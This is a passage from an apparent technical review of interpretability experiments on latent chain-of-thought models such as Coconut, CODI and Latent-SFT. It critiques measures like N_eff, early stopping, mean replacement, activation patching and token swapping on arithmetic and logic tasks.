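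*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* has a similar limitation. It tests whether a model settles on an answer early or keeps two in competition, using yes-or-no questions because sampled answers to GSM8k problems rarely fall into two clear groups. This competition between yes and no is different from a choice between two valid solutions that both lead to yes.

### Counting complete solutions

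Deng and colleagues tested the second claim directly by examining how many of the MultiChain solutions to a problem are supported by the word mixtures in their method, Latent-SFT.

First they divide each solution into groups of r written tokens, where r is the number of tokens that one latent token replaced in training. They pair the first group with the first latent token, the second with the second, and so on. If p(x) is the probability that latent token t gives to word or number x, solution m receives the following mass at that position:

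mass(m, t) = Σ p(x), for tokens x that are in the solution's group and among the top 100

They then average the logarithm of the mass over the T positions and turn the scores into shares with a softmax:

score(m) = (1/T) Σₜ log(mass(m, t) + ε)

P(m) = exp(score(m)) / Σⱼ exp(score(j))

The small constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Two numbers summarise the shares:

N_eff = exp(−Σ P(m) log P(m))

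Top-2 ratio = second-largest share / largest share

The effective number of solutions, N_eff, is 1 when one solution has the whole share and M when M solutions have equal shares. Deng and colleagues found an average N_eff of roughly 3 to 4 and an average Top-2 ratio above 0.6. They conclude that Latent-SFT carries several solutions in superposition.

### What N_eff leaves out

A high N_eff can mean that the latent tokens support all the solutions equally or that they support none of them, because the softmax keeps only the differences between scores. If four solutions each receive a mass of 0.2 at every position, N_eff is 4. If each receives 0.002, every score falls by the same amount and N_eff is still 4. If none of their tokens are in the top 100, every score equals log ε and N_eff is again 4.

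This affects how to interpret the average N_eff of 3 to 4. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's combined set, which includes MultiChain, has a median of five solutions per problem. A model whose latent tokens were unrelated to any of these solutions could score close to five. To show real support, N_eff would need to be reported with the mass itself.

N_eff also stays high when one solution has clearly more support than another. Suppose two solutions have scores of −1.0 and −1.5, which correspond to typical masses of 37 and 22 percent. Their shares are 62 and 38 percent, so the Top-2 ratio is 0.61 and N_eff is 1.94, close to the value of 2 that equal support would give.

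Deng and colleagues treat values above 1.7 as evidence of parallel reasoning, and describe this threshold as a split of about 70 to 30 between two solutions. That split gives 1.84, and 1.7 corresponds to about 78–22. The error matters little for averages of 3 to 4. More seriously, the threshold accounts for overlap between only two solutions, while a typical problem has about five.

Overlap is common because valid solutions use many of the same numbers. In the ducks problem, 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 16 − 3 = 13 both start with 16, a minus sign and 3. A latent token that represents this opening supports both solutions, even if the model then calculates only the 9. Brackets and equals signs count too, although they occur in every solution. Deng and colleagues found a higher N_eff when each latent token replaced four written tokens instead of two. That could reflect more parallel reasoning, but larger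 groups also have more tokens in common.

The logarithm, by contrast, can lower N_eff. If a solution gets no mass at one position, log ε can greatly reduce its average, so N_eff may not count a solution that is present but whose steps don't line up with the latent tokens. N_eff is therefore not necessarily high when the masses differ.

Deng and colleagues do not report a control with unrelated solutions, which would add solutions from other problems to the list and check that their shares are close to zero. Another baseline would be a model that writes out a single solution, with its next-word probabilities scored in the same way. If that model also had an N_eff of 3 or 4, shared tokens would be the likely explanation. A stricter measure would count only values that distinguish the solutions, such as 7, 13 and 32 in the ducks problem.

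### Why Latent-SFT may differ from Coconut and CODI

Deng and colleagues give no N_eff for Coconut or CODI, so it is unclear whether those models would score lower. The way Latent-SFT is trained gives a reason to expect that they would. In the first phase, an encoder reads a written solution and turns each group of two or four tokens into a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The latent token is the average of the vocabulary embeddings, weighted by this distribution, and must contain enough information to reconstruct the remaining steps. In the second phase, the model learns to produce these distributions itself, with random noise added to the targets.

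Latent-SFT's training favors latent tokens that spread their probability over several words, and it teaches the model to use these mixtures. Coconut and CODI put no such constraint on their latent tokens, and Soft Thinking gives mixtures to a model that wasn't trained to use them. The collapse in QwQ-32B therefore doesn't rule out superposition in Latent-SFT. The mixtures also improved accuracy. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Latent-SFT scored 52.4 percent on GSM8k, but only 41.1 percent when ordinary hidden states replaced the mixtures.

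But the encoder compresses one recorded solution at a time. A latent token that replaces "16 − 3 −" has to spread its probability over 16, 3 and a minus sign to represent a single calculation. In a separate test, Deng and colleagues found that for almost all problems, each latent token had on average more than one token of the recorded solution near the top of its list. Compressing a single solution could therefore produce much of the spread, and other solutions would get some of the probability because they share tokens with the recorded one. In the ducks problem, the top-ranked tokens formed a string of digits and symbols that Deng and colleagues call unintelligible to humans, so we can't tell from the readings which solutions are present.

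### Training on several valid solutions

If latent tokens can hold several solutions, training on more than one solution per problem might help. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning*, cite earlier experiments in which neither Coconut nor CODI benefited from training on additional valid solutions. They repeated the test with CODI on GPT-2 and measured how often at least one of 512 sampled answers was correct. With the additional solutions, the average went from 52.3 to 52.0 percent on three arithmetic tests and from 28.4 to 37.0 percent on three harder mathematics tests. Single-attempt accuracy fell slightly on both groups.

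The gain on harder problems shows that CODI can learn from the additional solutions, but it doesn't show that one set of latent tokens holds several of them. The training could just have made CODI's answers more varied.

Kim and colleagues' model instead generates a new set of six latent tokens from random noise for each attempt, so different solutions could occupy different sets and no single vector would have to hold them all. At least one of 512 attempts was correct for 54.7 percent of the arithmetic problems and 39.8 percent of the harder ones. When all the attempts shared one set of latent tokens, the figures were still 54.0 and 38.5 percent. Most of the variety evidently came from sampling the answers rather than from sampling different latent solutions.

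They also deliberately mixed complete solutions by averaging the embeddings of two solutions at each position. They used a model trained on written steps and 10,000 pairs of correct solutions. The two solutions in each pair solved the same problem, with the same number of steps and the same number of tokens in each step. The model answered correctly for 99.99 percent of the pairs. When the second solution came from a different problem, accuracy fell to 44.33 percent.

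A model can thus receive two valid solutions at once and still answer correctly, but it may not have to use either. If both solutions end with the answer in the same position, averaging leaves that token unchanged and the model can copy it. Mixing in another problem's solution adds a competing answer, which would explain why accuracy fell to a little under half. To rule out copying, one could remove the last step from both solutions. For the ducks problem, the mixture would then contain 7 from one solution and 32 from the other, and the model would have to finish the calculation from one or both numbers.

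## Whether the decoded steps affect the answer

A number can appear in a latent token, change correctly when the question changes, and still have no effect on the answer. To test whether the answer depends on the tokens, researchers keep the question the same and remove, replace or exchange the tokens.

### Stopping early

The simplest test is to cut the latent reasoning short. Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the closing marker after zero to five latent tokens instead of six, made the model answer, and compared the result with its answer after all six. The first match is the smallest number of tokens that gives the same answer as six. The stable match is the smallest number from which the answer no longer changes. If a model answered 12, 18, 20, 18, 18, 18 and 18 after zero to six tokens, its first match would be at one token and its stable match at three.

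The table gives the average stable match as a share of the full reasoning. For the models that write out their reasoning, Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed whole steps from the end.

| Model | GSM8k-Aug | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 69.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 53.6% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 22.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
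| Written reasoning, GPT-2 | 99.3% | 47.1% | 97.7% |
| Written reasoning, Llama-3.2-1B | 90.6% | 54.7% | 74.7% |

On the two logic datasets, the models almost never need a latent token, which agrees with what Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found when they removed the tokens on ProsQA. The tokens don't make the models more confident either, since the models already gave their eventual answer an average probability close to 1 with no latent tokens.

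On arithmetic, by contrast, Coconut on GPT-2 needs about four of its six tokens on average before its answer settles. This doesn't show that the model ignores the last two tokens when it has them, because it may do the remaining work at the answer position only when the reasoning stops early.

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* reports a similar difference between tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the models reached the right answer within the first few tokens for most of the problems they could solve. On GSM8K, several models kept solving more problems up to the sixth token. But this measure counts a problem as solved from the first token at which the right answer appears, even if the answer is wrong again at a later token, so the number of solved problems can't fall.

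### Replacing the tokens with their average

Early stopping also changes the length of the sequence, and a CODI model has never had to answer after only two or three latent tokens. Mean replacement avoids this problem. Dilgren and Wiegreffe averaged the latent tokens at each of the six positions over a validation set, then gave the model these six averages for every question. The averages roughly resemble normal latent tokens but contain no information about the particular problem.

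On PrOntoQA and ProsQA, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On GSM8k-Aug, it fell by between 5.8 and 31.5 points. Each model's remaining accuracy is useful to compare with that of a separate model trained to answer immediately.

| Model | Normal accuracy | With average tokens | Separate model that answers immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 33.1% | 7.1% | 16.8% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 42.2% | 10.7% | 16.8% |
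| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 35.7% | 29.9% | 30.1% |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 56.0% | 31.0% | 30.1% |

The two Llama models fall to about the level of a model without latent reasoning, as expected if averaging removes the benefit of the tokens and does no other damage. The GPT-2 models fall well below that level. Either the average vectors disrupt them, or they never learned to work out answers directly from the question.

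In both cases the model uses information in the tokens about the arithmetic problem, but the test doesn't show what that information is. In the ducks problem, it could be the 9, the 13, or just a copy of the 16.

### One model that answers in three ways

Shen and colleagues found that CODI on Llama-3.2-1B scored 24.7 points higher than a separate direct-answer model, but only CODI had trained on written solutions. In late 2025, interpretability researchers removed this difference by training one network to answer immediately, after written steps, or after latent tokens. Special markers after the question select the mode. All three modes share the same weights and training data, so a difference between them should come from the reasoning itself.

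Dilgren and Wiegreffe used this design for 12 models. The table shows accuracy on GSM8k, with the six researchers' own model in the last row.

| Model | Immediate answer | Latent reasoning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4% | 22.1% | 41.3% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 29.2% | 30.1% | 59.4% |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% |
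| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B (six researchers) | 36.7% | 41.6% | 42.1% |

On the logic problems, accuracy differed by at most 0.4 points between immediate and latent answers. The Coconut version of GPT-2 scored 94.2 percent on ProsQA with or without the latent tokens, while a GPT-2 trained only on answers scored 76.0 percent. Coconut's advantage on ProsQA therefore seems to come from its training.

Latent reasoning changed accuracy on arithmetic by between −2.4 and +5.9 points. The last two rows differ, although both are for CODI on the same base model. The six researchers trained on a mixture of GSM8k and CommonsenseQA, and their model was much worse at written reasoning, so the two training runs clearly differed. On MultiArith, an easier arithmetic test, their model gained 15.6 points from latent reasoning.

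These small gains are consistent with the large losses from averaging, because averaging tests what a trained model relies on, while three-mode training tests whether a network could have learned to manage without it. Training the three modes jointly may also weaken latent reasoning. Coconut on GPT-2 scored 33.1 percent when trained for latent reasoning alone, but 22.1 percent in the latent mode of the three-mode model.

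### Replacing one intermediate result with another

The researchers then asked what the latent tokens of their CODI model contain. They wrote 20 word-problem templates, each with three variable numbers and three steps, and generated 1,000 problems using numbers from 1 to 10. One template is the team problem, in which 3 members recruit 5 more and each member then recruits 2 people. The expected steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24.

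Vocabulary projection showed the first result in the third latent vector and the second in the fifth. Both had high probabilities even in problems the model got wrong. The final answer didn't appear in the latent vectors, which is expected given CODI's training.

To see whether the model uses these values, the researchers turned to activation patching, which replaces an internal vector with one from another run. They overwrote one latent vector at a time with one of three substitutes:

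- the average vector from other problems with the same intermediate results
- the average vector from problems with different intermediate results
- a random vector

In the third and fifth positions, averages from problems with different results lowered accuracy noticeably, while averages from problems with the same results left it unchanged. In the other positions, neither kind of average made a difference, and in the last two, even random vectors did not lower accuracy. The model seems to use the third and fifth vectors mainly for the two results they hold.

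The researchers also tested whether the latent vectors are enough to produce the answer without the numbers in the question. For each template, they averaged the model's internal states on the question over 50 versions with different numbers, which kept the structure of the problem but obscured the specific numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. When they put the original latent vectors back, accuracy rose to about 20 percent, compared with 55 percent for the intact question. Average vectors from other problems with the same intermediate results worked just as well, and vectors with different results didn't help.

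The latent vectors can therefore be enough in some problems. The limit of 20 percent may be partly due to the templates. In the team problem, the last step needs only 8 and 16, which are both in the latent vectors. If another template's last step used a number from the question, the model couldn't complete that step, because averaging has removed the number.

### Two solutions to the team problem

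Patching can separate solutions that no change to the question can separate. The team problem also has a shorter solution. After the first recruitment there are 8 members, and each of them becomes a group of three (the member and two recruits), so the total is 8 × (1 + 2) = 24. With x members, y recruits and z further recruits per member, the two solutions are:

(x + y) + (x + y)z = (x + y)(1 + z)

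The two solutions agree for all values of x, y and z, so forward chaining could never distinguish them by their answers. Only the first solution uses the 16. If an experimenter replaces the 16 with a 20 and leaves the question unchanged, a model that follows the first solution should answer 8 + 20 = 28, while one that follows the second should still answer 24.

Replacing the 8 can separate further solutions. The table shows what three of them predict if the later steps use the patched value.

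| Last steps of the solution | 8 becomes 9 | 16 becomes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24 | 27 | 28 |
| 8 × (1 + 2) = 24 | 27 | 24 |
| 8 × 2 = 16, then 3 + 5 + 16 = 24 | 26 | 28 |

The two replacements together distinguish all three solutions, but neither does so alone. In the third solution, the model calculates the 16 from the stored 8, then takes the 3 and the 5 from the question. This solution is plausible for CODI because the answer position can attend directly to the question.

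For the second replacement, the researchers overwrote the fifth vector with an average vector for a different second result, and counted how often the model gave the answer that follows from the new value. The model almost never gave that answer without patching. It gave that answer much more often with the average vector than with no patching or with a random vector. Every version they tried did better than the random vector, whether the average came from the same template or from other templates. However, they say the rate was still not very high.

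When the answer changes as predicted, the model must have used the second result. This is strong evidence that it didn't follow the shorter solution in those runs, although the researchers didn't report the team problem separately from the other templates.

The other runs are ambiguous. The model may have followed the shorter solution, leaving the 16 decodable but unused. It may normally use the 16 but have recovered it from the question or another position after the patch. The average vector may also have been too imprecise for the model to treat as a 20, or may have disrupted the model enough to produce an unrelated number. An answer that stays at 24 fits the first two explanations equally well, so it isn't evidence for the shorter solution by itself.

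The same test would suit the medals problem. In CODI's readings, the total of 39 appeared before Izzy's 17 medals, so the model may have found the total without using the 17. If an experimenter changed the 17 to a 20, a model that adds Ali's and Izzy's medals should get 42, while one that calculates 2 × 22 − 5 should still get 39. Because the 39 appears before the 17, the experimenter would have to check the later copy of the total as well as the final answer.

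### Removing one step at a time

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* applies a cruder test to more models. It sets one latent token to zero, lets the model recompute everything after it, and records how often the final answer changes. This share is the flip rate:

Flip(t) = share of problems whose answer changes when token t becomes zero

On GSM8K, several models had flip rates of 10 to 20 percent or more. On CommonsenseQA, most rates were below 10 percent. Coconut generally had higher rates than CODI, and larger base models had lower ones. The rates also varied by position and often peaked in the middle, so the six tokens don't all contribute equally.

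*Scratchpad Thinking* (2025) proposes, based partly on activation patching, that such differences arise in CODI because even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps do the calculations. This agrees well with the results in the third and fifth vectors of the team problem, but it doesn't seem to hold for latent reasoning in general. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw a similar pattern in CODI on GPT-2, but not in Coconut, and CODI on Llama had no clear alternation.

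*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* also measures how earlier tokens affect later ones. It sets token t to zero and calculates how far this shifts the model's probabilities for the correct answer, as read out at a later token s. The shifts for all pairs of tokens form a map of influence. In models that write out their reasoning, at least 60 percent of the influence was between neighbouring steps. In latent reasoning, a much larger share was between distant tokens, especially from early tokens to the last one in Coconut. The paper concludes that influence often bypasses the steps in between.

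The measurement does not establish that conclusion. Setting token 1 to zero makes the model recompute tokens 2 to 5 before the readout at token 6, so the shift at token 6 includes any effects passed through them. A strict chain could give the same result if the answer only becomes clear at the end, because a disturbance would then show up most strongly there. Long-range influence is also compatible with ordinary step-by-step arithmetic. For example, the first solution to the team problem uses the 8 in the second step and again in the last.

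### Exchanging tokens between questions

Another test is to replace a model's latent tokens with those it produced for a different question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on PrOntoQA, once with Coconut and once with written reasoning, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They then randomly swapped the latent tokens or the written reasoning between questions.

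| Model | Accuracy with written reasoning, before and after | Accuracy with latent tokens, before and after | Latent answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's tokens are placeholders and that the model reasons elsewhere. That seems right for these models on this exam, but we can infer little about arithmetic from it. The models had learned latent reasoning only on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut doesn't need its tokens even for the problems it trained on. That training would not teach a model to store facts about law or chemistry in its tokens.

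The last column also shows that the tokens had some effect, which accuracy alone would not reveal. Llama 3 changed 17.9 percent of its answers while its accuracy stayed the same, so about as many answers must have become right as became wrong.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues shifted the tokens in directions associated with a particular attitude, such as cheerfulness. Shifting written tokens often changed the tone or attitude of the response, but shifting latent tokens rarely did. This experiment tests whether latent tokens carry an attitude, not whether they carry a calculation.

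They also trained a Coconut model on exam questions in which 75 percent of the correct answers were option C. About 70 percent of its wrong answers were then C, up from about 30 percent. They take this as a sign that Coconut encourages shortcuts. But they didn't train a written-reasoning model on the same data, so the bias in the data could explain the result without any contribution from the latent tokens.

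*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* reports an even weaker effect from transplanting tokens. Transplanting all latent tokens from one problem to another changed 2.5 percent of the answers, while transplanting a written chain of thought changed 95 percent. The paper still describes the latent tokens as transferring a reasoning plan, because 48.3 percent of the transplants pushed the model towards the other problem's answer. If that figure is the share of transplants that made the other problem's answer more probable, it is about what chance would give.

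In the same study, removing all the latent tokens changed 10.7 percent of the answers, more than four times as many as the transplants did. If the model needed the tokens' content, the wrong content should have been at least as harmful as none. Much of the effect of removal may therefore come from the unfamiliar gap it leaves.

Small changes designed to favour the correct answer had more effect. A single adjustment in the direction that most increased that answer's probability changed 24.1 percent of the answers. Changing a latent token in a suitable direction can therefore change the answer. But this method selects the direction for its effect, and the model may never use that direction in a normal run.

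### How dependence on the tokens changes during training

During training, Coconut became less responsive to edits that reversed the answer to a ProsQA problem. Jin and colleagues also tested whether the latent tokens lost influence over the same period. They replaced all the latent tokens with random noise, scaled to the length of the original vectors, and recorded how often the answer changed. They repeated the test on two versions of GSM8K, one that asks for a number and one that offers a choice between the correct number and a wrong one.

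| Task | Answers changed by noise, early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | 13.9% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K with two options | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| GSM8K with an open answer | 64.1% | 87.4% |

The percentages for the two versions of GSM8K are not directly comparable, because a model that guesses between two options will still repeat its earlier answer about half the time, while one that guesses a number will hardly ever repeat it. The opposite trends are more informative. On the same problems, a network can rely more or less on its latent tokens depending on the form of the answer. With two options, the model may be able to rule out the wrong number without calculating the right one. However, the networks were trained separately, and the wrong options may themselves have contained clues.

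Accuracy was a poor guide to how much Coconut's answers depended on its latent tokens. In the two-option version, Coconut was more accurate than written reasoning (86.8 versus 82.8 percent) but became less sensitive to those tokens. Replacing them with zeros corrected 18.0 percent of the wrong answers. In the open version, Coconut was less accurate than written reasoning (35.6 versus 44.6 percent) but became more sensitive to the tokens.

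On ProsQA, Coconut's ability to respond to edits is separate from its use of latent tokens. Jin and colleagues selected 41 edited problems for which Coconut gave the new correct answer both in the middle of training and near the end. For each problem, they measured how much adding noise to the latent tokens reduced the model's preference for its chosen answer over the alternative, in log probability. The median reduction fell from 1.93 in the middle of training to 0.13 near the end, when the latent tokens had almost no effect on the answer.

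Exchanging latent tokens between the original and edited versions of each problem, at three points in training, changed only 2 of 2,430 answers. The exchanges had little effect even at the earliest point, before the sharp drop in responsiveness, when only the first two reasoning steps were latent and the model still wrote the rest as text. Most of the edits changed the last link on the path, so the model probably used the written steps to follow them. In a later training run, the model followed 56 percent of the edits when it could write its later steps and 28 percent when all its reasoning was latent. The drop may therefore reflect the loss of useful written steps more than any change in what the latent tokens do.

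### Why the results differ

Studies disagree mostly because they test models on different tasks. The latent tokens have little effect on logic problems and multiple-choice questions, where the model can usually get the answer directly from the question. They have a much larger effect when the model has to calculate a number. Claims that latent tokens are placeholders come largely from logic and multiple-choice tasks, while the patching results for CODI come from calculation tasks.

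The size of the base model also matters. A larger one can do more arithmetic in one pass, so it should depend less on any single latent token, as the falling flip rates suggest. The training recipe may matter just as much. With Llama as the base model, averaging lowered Coconut's score by 5.8 points and CODI's by 25.0 points.

The type of intervention can change the result even when the model and the task stay the same. Jin and colleagues tested CODI on Llama-3.2-1B and found that replacing the latent tokens with averages changed 0.39 percent of the ProsQA answers, while noise changed 1.40 percent and zeros changed 36.91 percent. A vector of zeros is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the large effect probably comes from the unfamiliar input rather than from a heavy reliance on latent tokens for logic.

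*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* uses zeros in its main experiments and acknowledges this risk. It compares six kinds of replacement in CODI on Llama and finds similar patterns across the six positions, although weaker replacements change fewer answers. This supports its finding that some positions matter more than others, but gives less support to the exact flip rates or to comparisons between models, since zeros may affect models differently.

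### When another route supplies the same value

Even a well-chosen replacement can fail to reveal a step that the model uses, because the answer position can attend to the question and to every latent token. If two of these sources contain the same value, the model can lose either one and still answer correctly.

Liang and Pan studied a small CODI model for modular arithmetic. In the two-step task, the model needs the intermediate value s₂ to calculate the answer. When they stopped the answer position from reading the opening marker, the six latent tokens and the closing marker, accuracy fell to 3.8 percent. They then restored access to one source at a time, and any one of the first four latent tokens was enough to recover most of the accuracy. Since each of these four can supply s₂ alone, removing just one should have little effect, even though the model needs at least one of them.

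Liang and Pan changed the second input, then restored the original hidden state at the opening marker after the second layer. This returned accuracy to 100 percent, but the model could not answer well when the answer position could read only from the marker. The marker evidently passes the information to the latent tokens, where the answer position reads it. Patching therefore shows that a position affects the answer, but not that the answer comes directly from it.

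The timing of the intervention matters here, as it did when Liang and Pan swapped hidden states between problems. Restoring the first latent token recovered about 80 percent of the accuracy, and restoring one of the later tokens recovered none. A researcher who patched only the fifth or sixth token would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use s₂.

In a problem with several valid solutions, the backup could be a different solution. Suppose a model's latent tokens contain both the 9 and the 32 from the ducks problem, and the model can reach 18 from either. Without the 9, it could still compute 32 − 6 − 8, and without the 32, it could still compute 9 × 2, so removing either number alone would make that number seem unnecessary. Removing both would show that the model needs at least one of them, unless it can recalculate them from the question.

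Changing the numbers would be more informative than removing them. If the 9 became a 10, the first solution would give 20 and the second would still give 18. If the 32 became a 34, the first would still give 18 and the second would give 20. A model that follows only one solution should respond to only one of these changes. A model that keeps the other solution as a backup might respond the same way, and the backup would show up only when the experimenter removed the value the model normally uses.

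## Whether the same readings appear without latent reasoning

Coconut's vectors show a 30 and then a 40 for Carmen's puzzles, possibly because of the loop that feeds each vector back into the model. Checking this requires an otherwise similar model without the loop. If its vectors show the same numbers, the pattern doesn't depend on the loop. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's random traces can't settle this, because they only test other solutions on the same model.

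*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* tests whether two well-known patterns also appear without latent reasoning: Coconut's apparent parallel search on ProsQA and the intermediate results in CODI's vectors on arithmetic.

### Four comparison models

The researchers trained Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 Small, separately for ProsQA and GSM8k-Aug, and compared them with four other versions of GPT-2:

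- **A pause model** goes through the same training stages as Coconut, but its latent positions receive fixed, learned embeddings instead of the previous hidden state. It can still compute at these positions, because its layers can attend to the question there.
- **A mixed-stage Coconut** keeps the feedback but disturbs the order of training. At each training step, it has a 30 percent chance of using a stage other than the current one.
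- **A written-reasoning model** learned to write out its steps.
- **Plain GPT-2** had no training on either task.

The last two models have no latent positions of their own, so the researchers forced some into the input and read them the same way. They later repeated the experiments with Llama-3.2-1B.

### The search pattern

To test whether the model was searching, the researchers let it produce k latent tokens, made it continue with "Every" (the word that begins a written step), and calculated the probability it gave each category k links from the start. In a breadth-first search, the probability should concentrate on fewer categories as k grows, and those categories should increasingly be ones that lead to the right answer. The table shows how often the most probable category led to the right answer.

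| Model | 1 latent token | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 65.1% | 63.2% | 85.2% | 92.9% |
| Pause model | 64.9% | 71.6% | 88.6% | 97.3% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 90.7% | 89.1% | 86.6% | 70.9% |
| CODI | 64.4% | 51.0% | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| Written-reasoning model | 83.9% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 70.3% |
| Plain GPT-2 | 68.8% | 55.6% | 51.3% | 57.7% |

The pause model reproduces Coconut's pattern without feedback. The entropy of its probabilities also falls similarly, from 0.51 to 0.13, compared with 0.47 to 0.14 in Coconut, on a scale where 1 means that all candidates are equally likely. The mixed-stage Coconut has the feedback but shows the opposite trend in accuracy. With Llama, the pause model again matches Coconut, but the mixed-stage version does not show the opposite trend.

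Plain GPT-2 solves 2.4 percent of ProsQA problems, but after one latent token it ranks a correct category first in 69 percent of cases. Coconut's 65 percent on the same measure is therefore not evidence that it performs a search.

The evidence for several candidates at the first latent token is weaker still. At that point, Coconut gives all the candidates a combined probability that rounds to zero, and the entropy of 0.47 describes only how they share it. The mixed-stage Coconut gives them a combined probability of 97 percent. One likely reason is that ordinary Coconut no longer writes early steps by the end of its training, while the mixed-stage version still does. The test may therefore partly measure which steps a model was still writing late in training.

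Coconut's latent tokens also barely change on ProsQA after the first one. Using each token as the prediction for the next gives an R² of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. A search that reaches new categories at each step should change the vectors more. The improvement in the table may come mainly from the test itself, which moves to categories closer to the answer as k increases. The set of problems also changes, since 461 problems have at least two candidates one link from the start, but only 182 have two candidates four links away.

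### The scratchpad pattern

For arithmetic, the researchers projected the vector at each latent position onto the vocabulary and compared the decoded tokens with the intermediate results of the recorded solution. They used three measures:

- **Hit rate:** the share of readings that contain at least one recorded result.
- **Step alignment:** the share of problems in which the first reading matches the first step, the second reading the second step, and so on, calculated separately for each position.
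- **Superposition rate:** the share of readings that contain at least two different recorded results.

| Model on GPT-2 | Hit rate | Superposition rate | Alignment, reading 1 | Reading 3 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 41.5% | 12.6% | 63.9% | 15.3% | 3.2% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 10.7% | 17.7% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Pause model | 62.1% | 23.1% | 48.3% | 18.7% | 4.2% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 42.1% | 9.4% | 28.3% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
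| Written-reasoning model | 28.2% | 7.5% | 35.2% | 9.7% | 2.0% |
| Plain GPT-2 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The pause model has the highest hit rate and superposition rate, but it solves only 26.4 percent of the problems, compared with 41.8 percent for CODI. The written-reasoning model never trained with latent positions, yet more than a quarter of its readings show a recorded result. Results can therefore be readable without feedback or latent training, although plain GPT-2 shows that some training on the task is necessary.

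Plain Llama has a hit rate of 30.7 percent, about the same as CODI's 30.2 percent. The mixed-stage Coconut has the lowest hit rate, 9.0 percent, but the highest accuracy of the models with latent positions, 51.7 percent, so the readings are a poor guide to these models' ability.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* takes the steep fall in step alignment as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. Alignment does fall, but the measure exaggerates how much. Many GSM8k problems have only two or three steps, so their recorded solutions have no step for a fifth reading to match. The narrow error margins at later positions suggest that these problems still count as failures. The measure also requires one step per reading. In Carmen's problem, Coconut showed 30, 40 and 70 in its second, fifth and seventh readings. These values are in the right order but would score zero for alignment at those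 positions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search is a fairer test of order because it checks only that operands come before results.

The superposition rate counts a reading only if both results come from the one recorded solution, so it doesn't measure rival solutions either. A reading with 30 and 40 would count for Carmen's puzzles, but a reading with 9 and 13 wouldn't count for the ducks problem, because the recorded solution has no 13.

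### Alternating between storage and computation

*Scratchpad Thinking* relied partly on sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into a small number of features, to show that CODI stores numbers at even-numbered steps and calculates at odd-numbered ones. Disturbing numerical features hurt performance most at the storage steps, and when the researchers forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the computation steps.

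The readings in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* show the same repeating pattern in CODI on GPT-2, but they also show why it can't be a general explanation. The table gives the hit rate at each of the seven readings. If steps are counted from zero, readings 1, 3, 5 and 7 are the even-numbered steps.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI, GPT-2 | 75% | 1% | 73% | 0% | 71% | 1% | 70% |
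| Coconut, GPT-2 | 29% | 73% | 20% | 72% | 30% | 65% | 29% |
| Written reasoning, GPT-2 | 52% | 7% | 41% | 10% | 39% | 12% | 36% |
| Pause model, GPT-2 | 65% | 66% | 64% | 62% | 60% | 59% | 59% |
| CODI, Llama | 72% | 20% | 1% | 44% | 20% | 2% | 53% |

Coconut also alternates, but its results appear at the positions where CODI's do not. This may come from its training, in which two latent tokens replace each written step. The written-reasoning model alternates as CODI does, but more weakly, so CODI's training method can't be the only cause. On the forum LessWrong, neverix reported a related similarity in attention, the mechanism by which one position draws on others. CODI's latent tokens attend to the operands of a calculation, and the written reasoning that CODI learns from also has meaningful attention patterns.

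In CODI on Llama, the results peak at every third reading instead. In the patching experiments on another CODI model built on the same Llama, the results were in the third and fifth vectors. The test problems were different, but the contrast suggests that where results are stored can vary between training runs as well as between methods. A researcher therefore can't assume that position 3 holds the first result without checking the model.

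None of this disproves the causal findings of *Scratchpad Thinking* for the model it studied. Hit rates show where results are readable, but a low hit rate at a position doesn't show that computation happens there, so the interventions remain the better evidence for a division of labour.

### Accuracy without the latent tokens

The researchers next removed all the latent tokens at test time. On ProsQA, this made almost no difference to any model except the mixed-stage Coconut on GPT-2, whose accuracy fell from 96.0 to 91.8 percent. The arithmetic results varied much more.

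| Model | GPT-2, with tokens | GPT-2, without | Llama, with tokens | Llama, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 12.1% |
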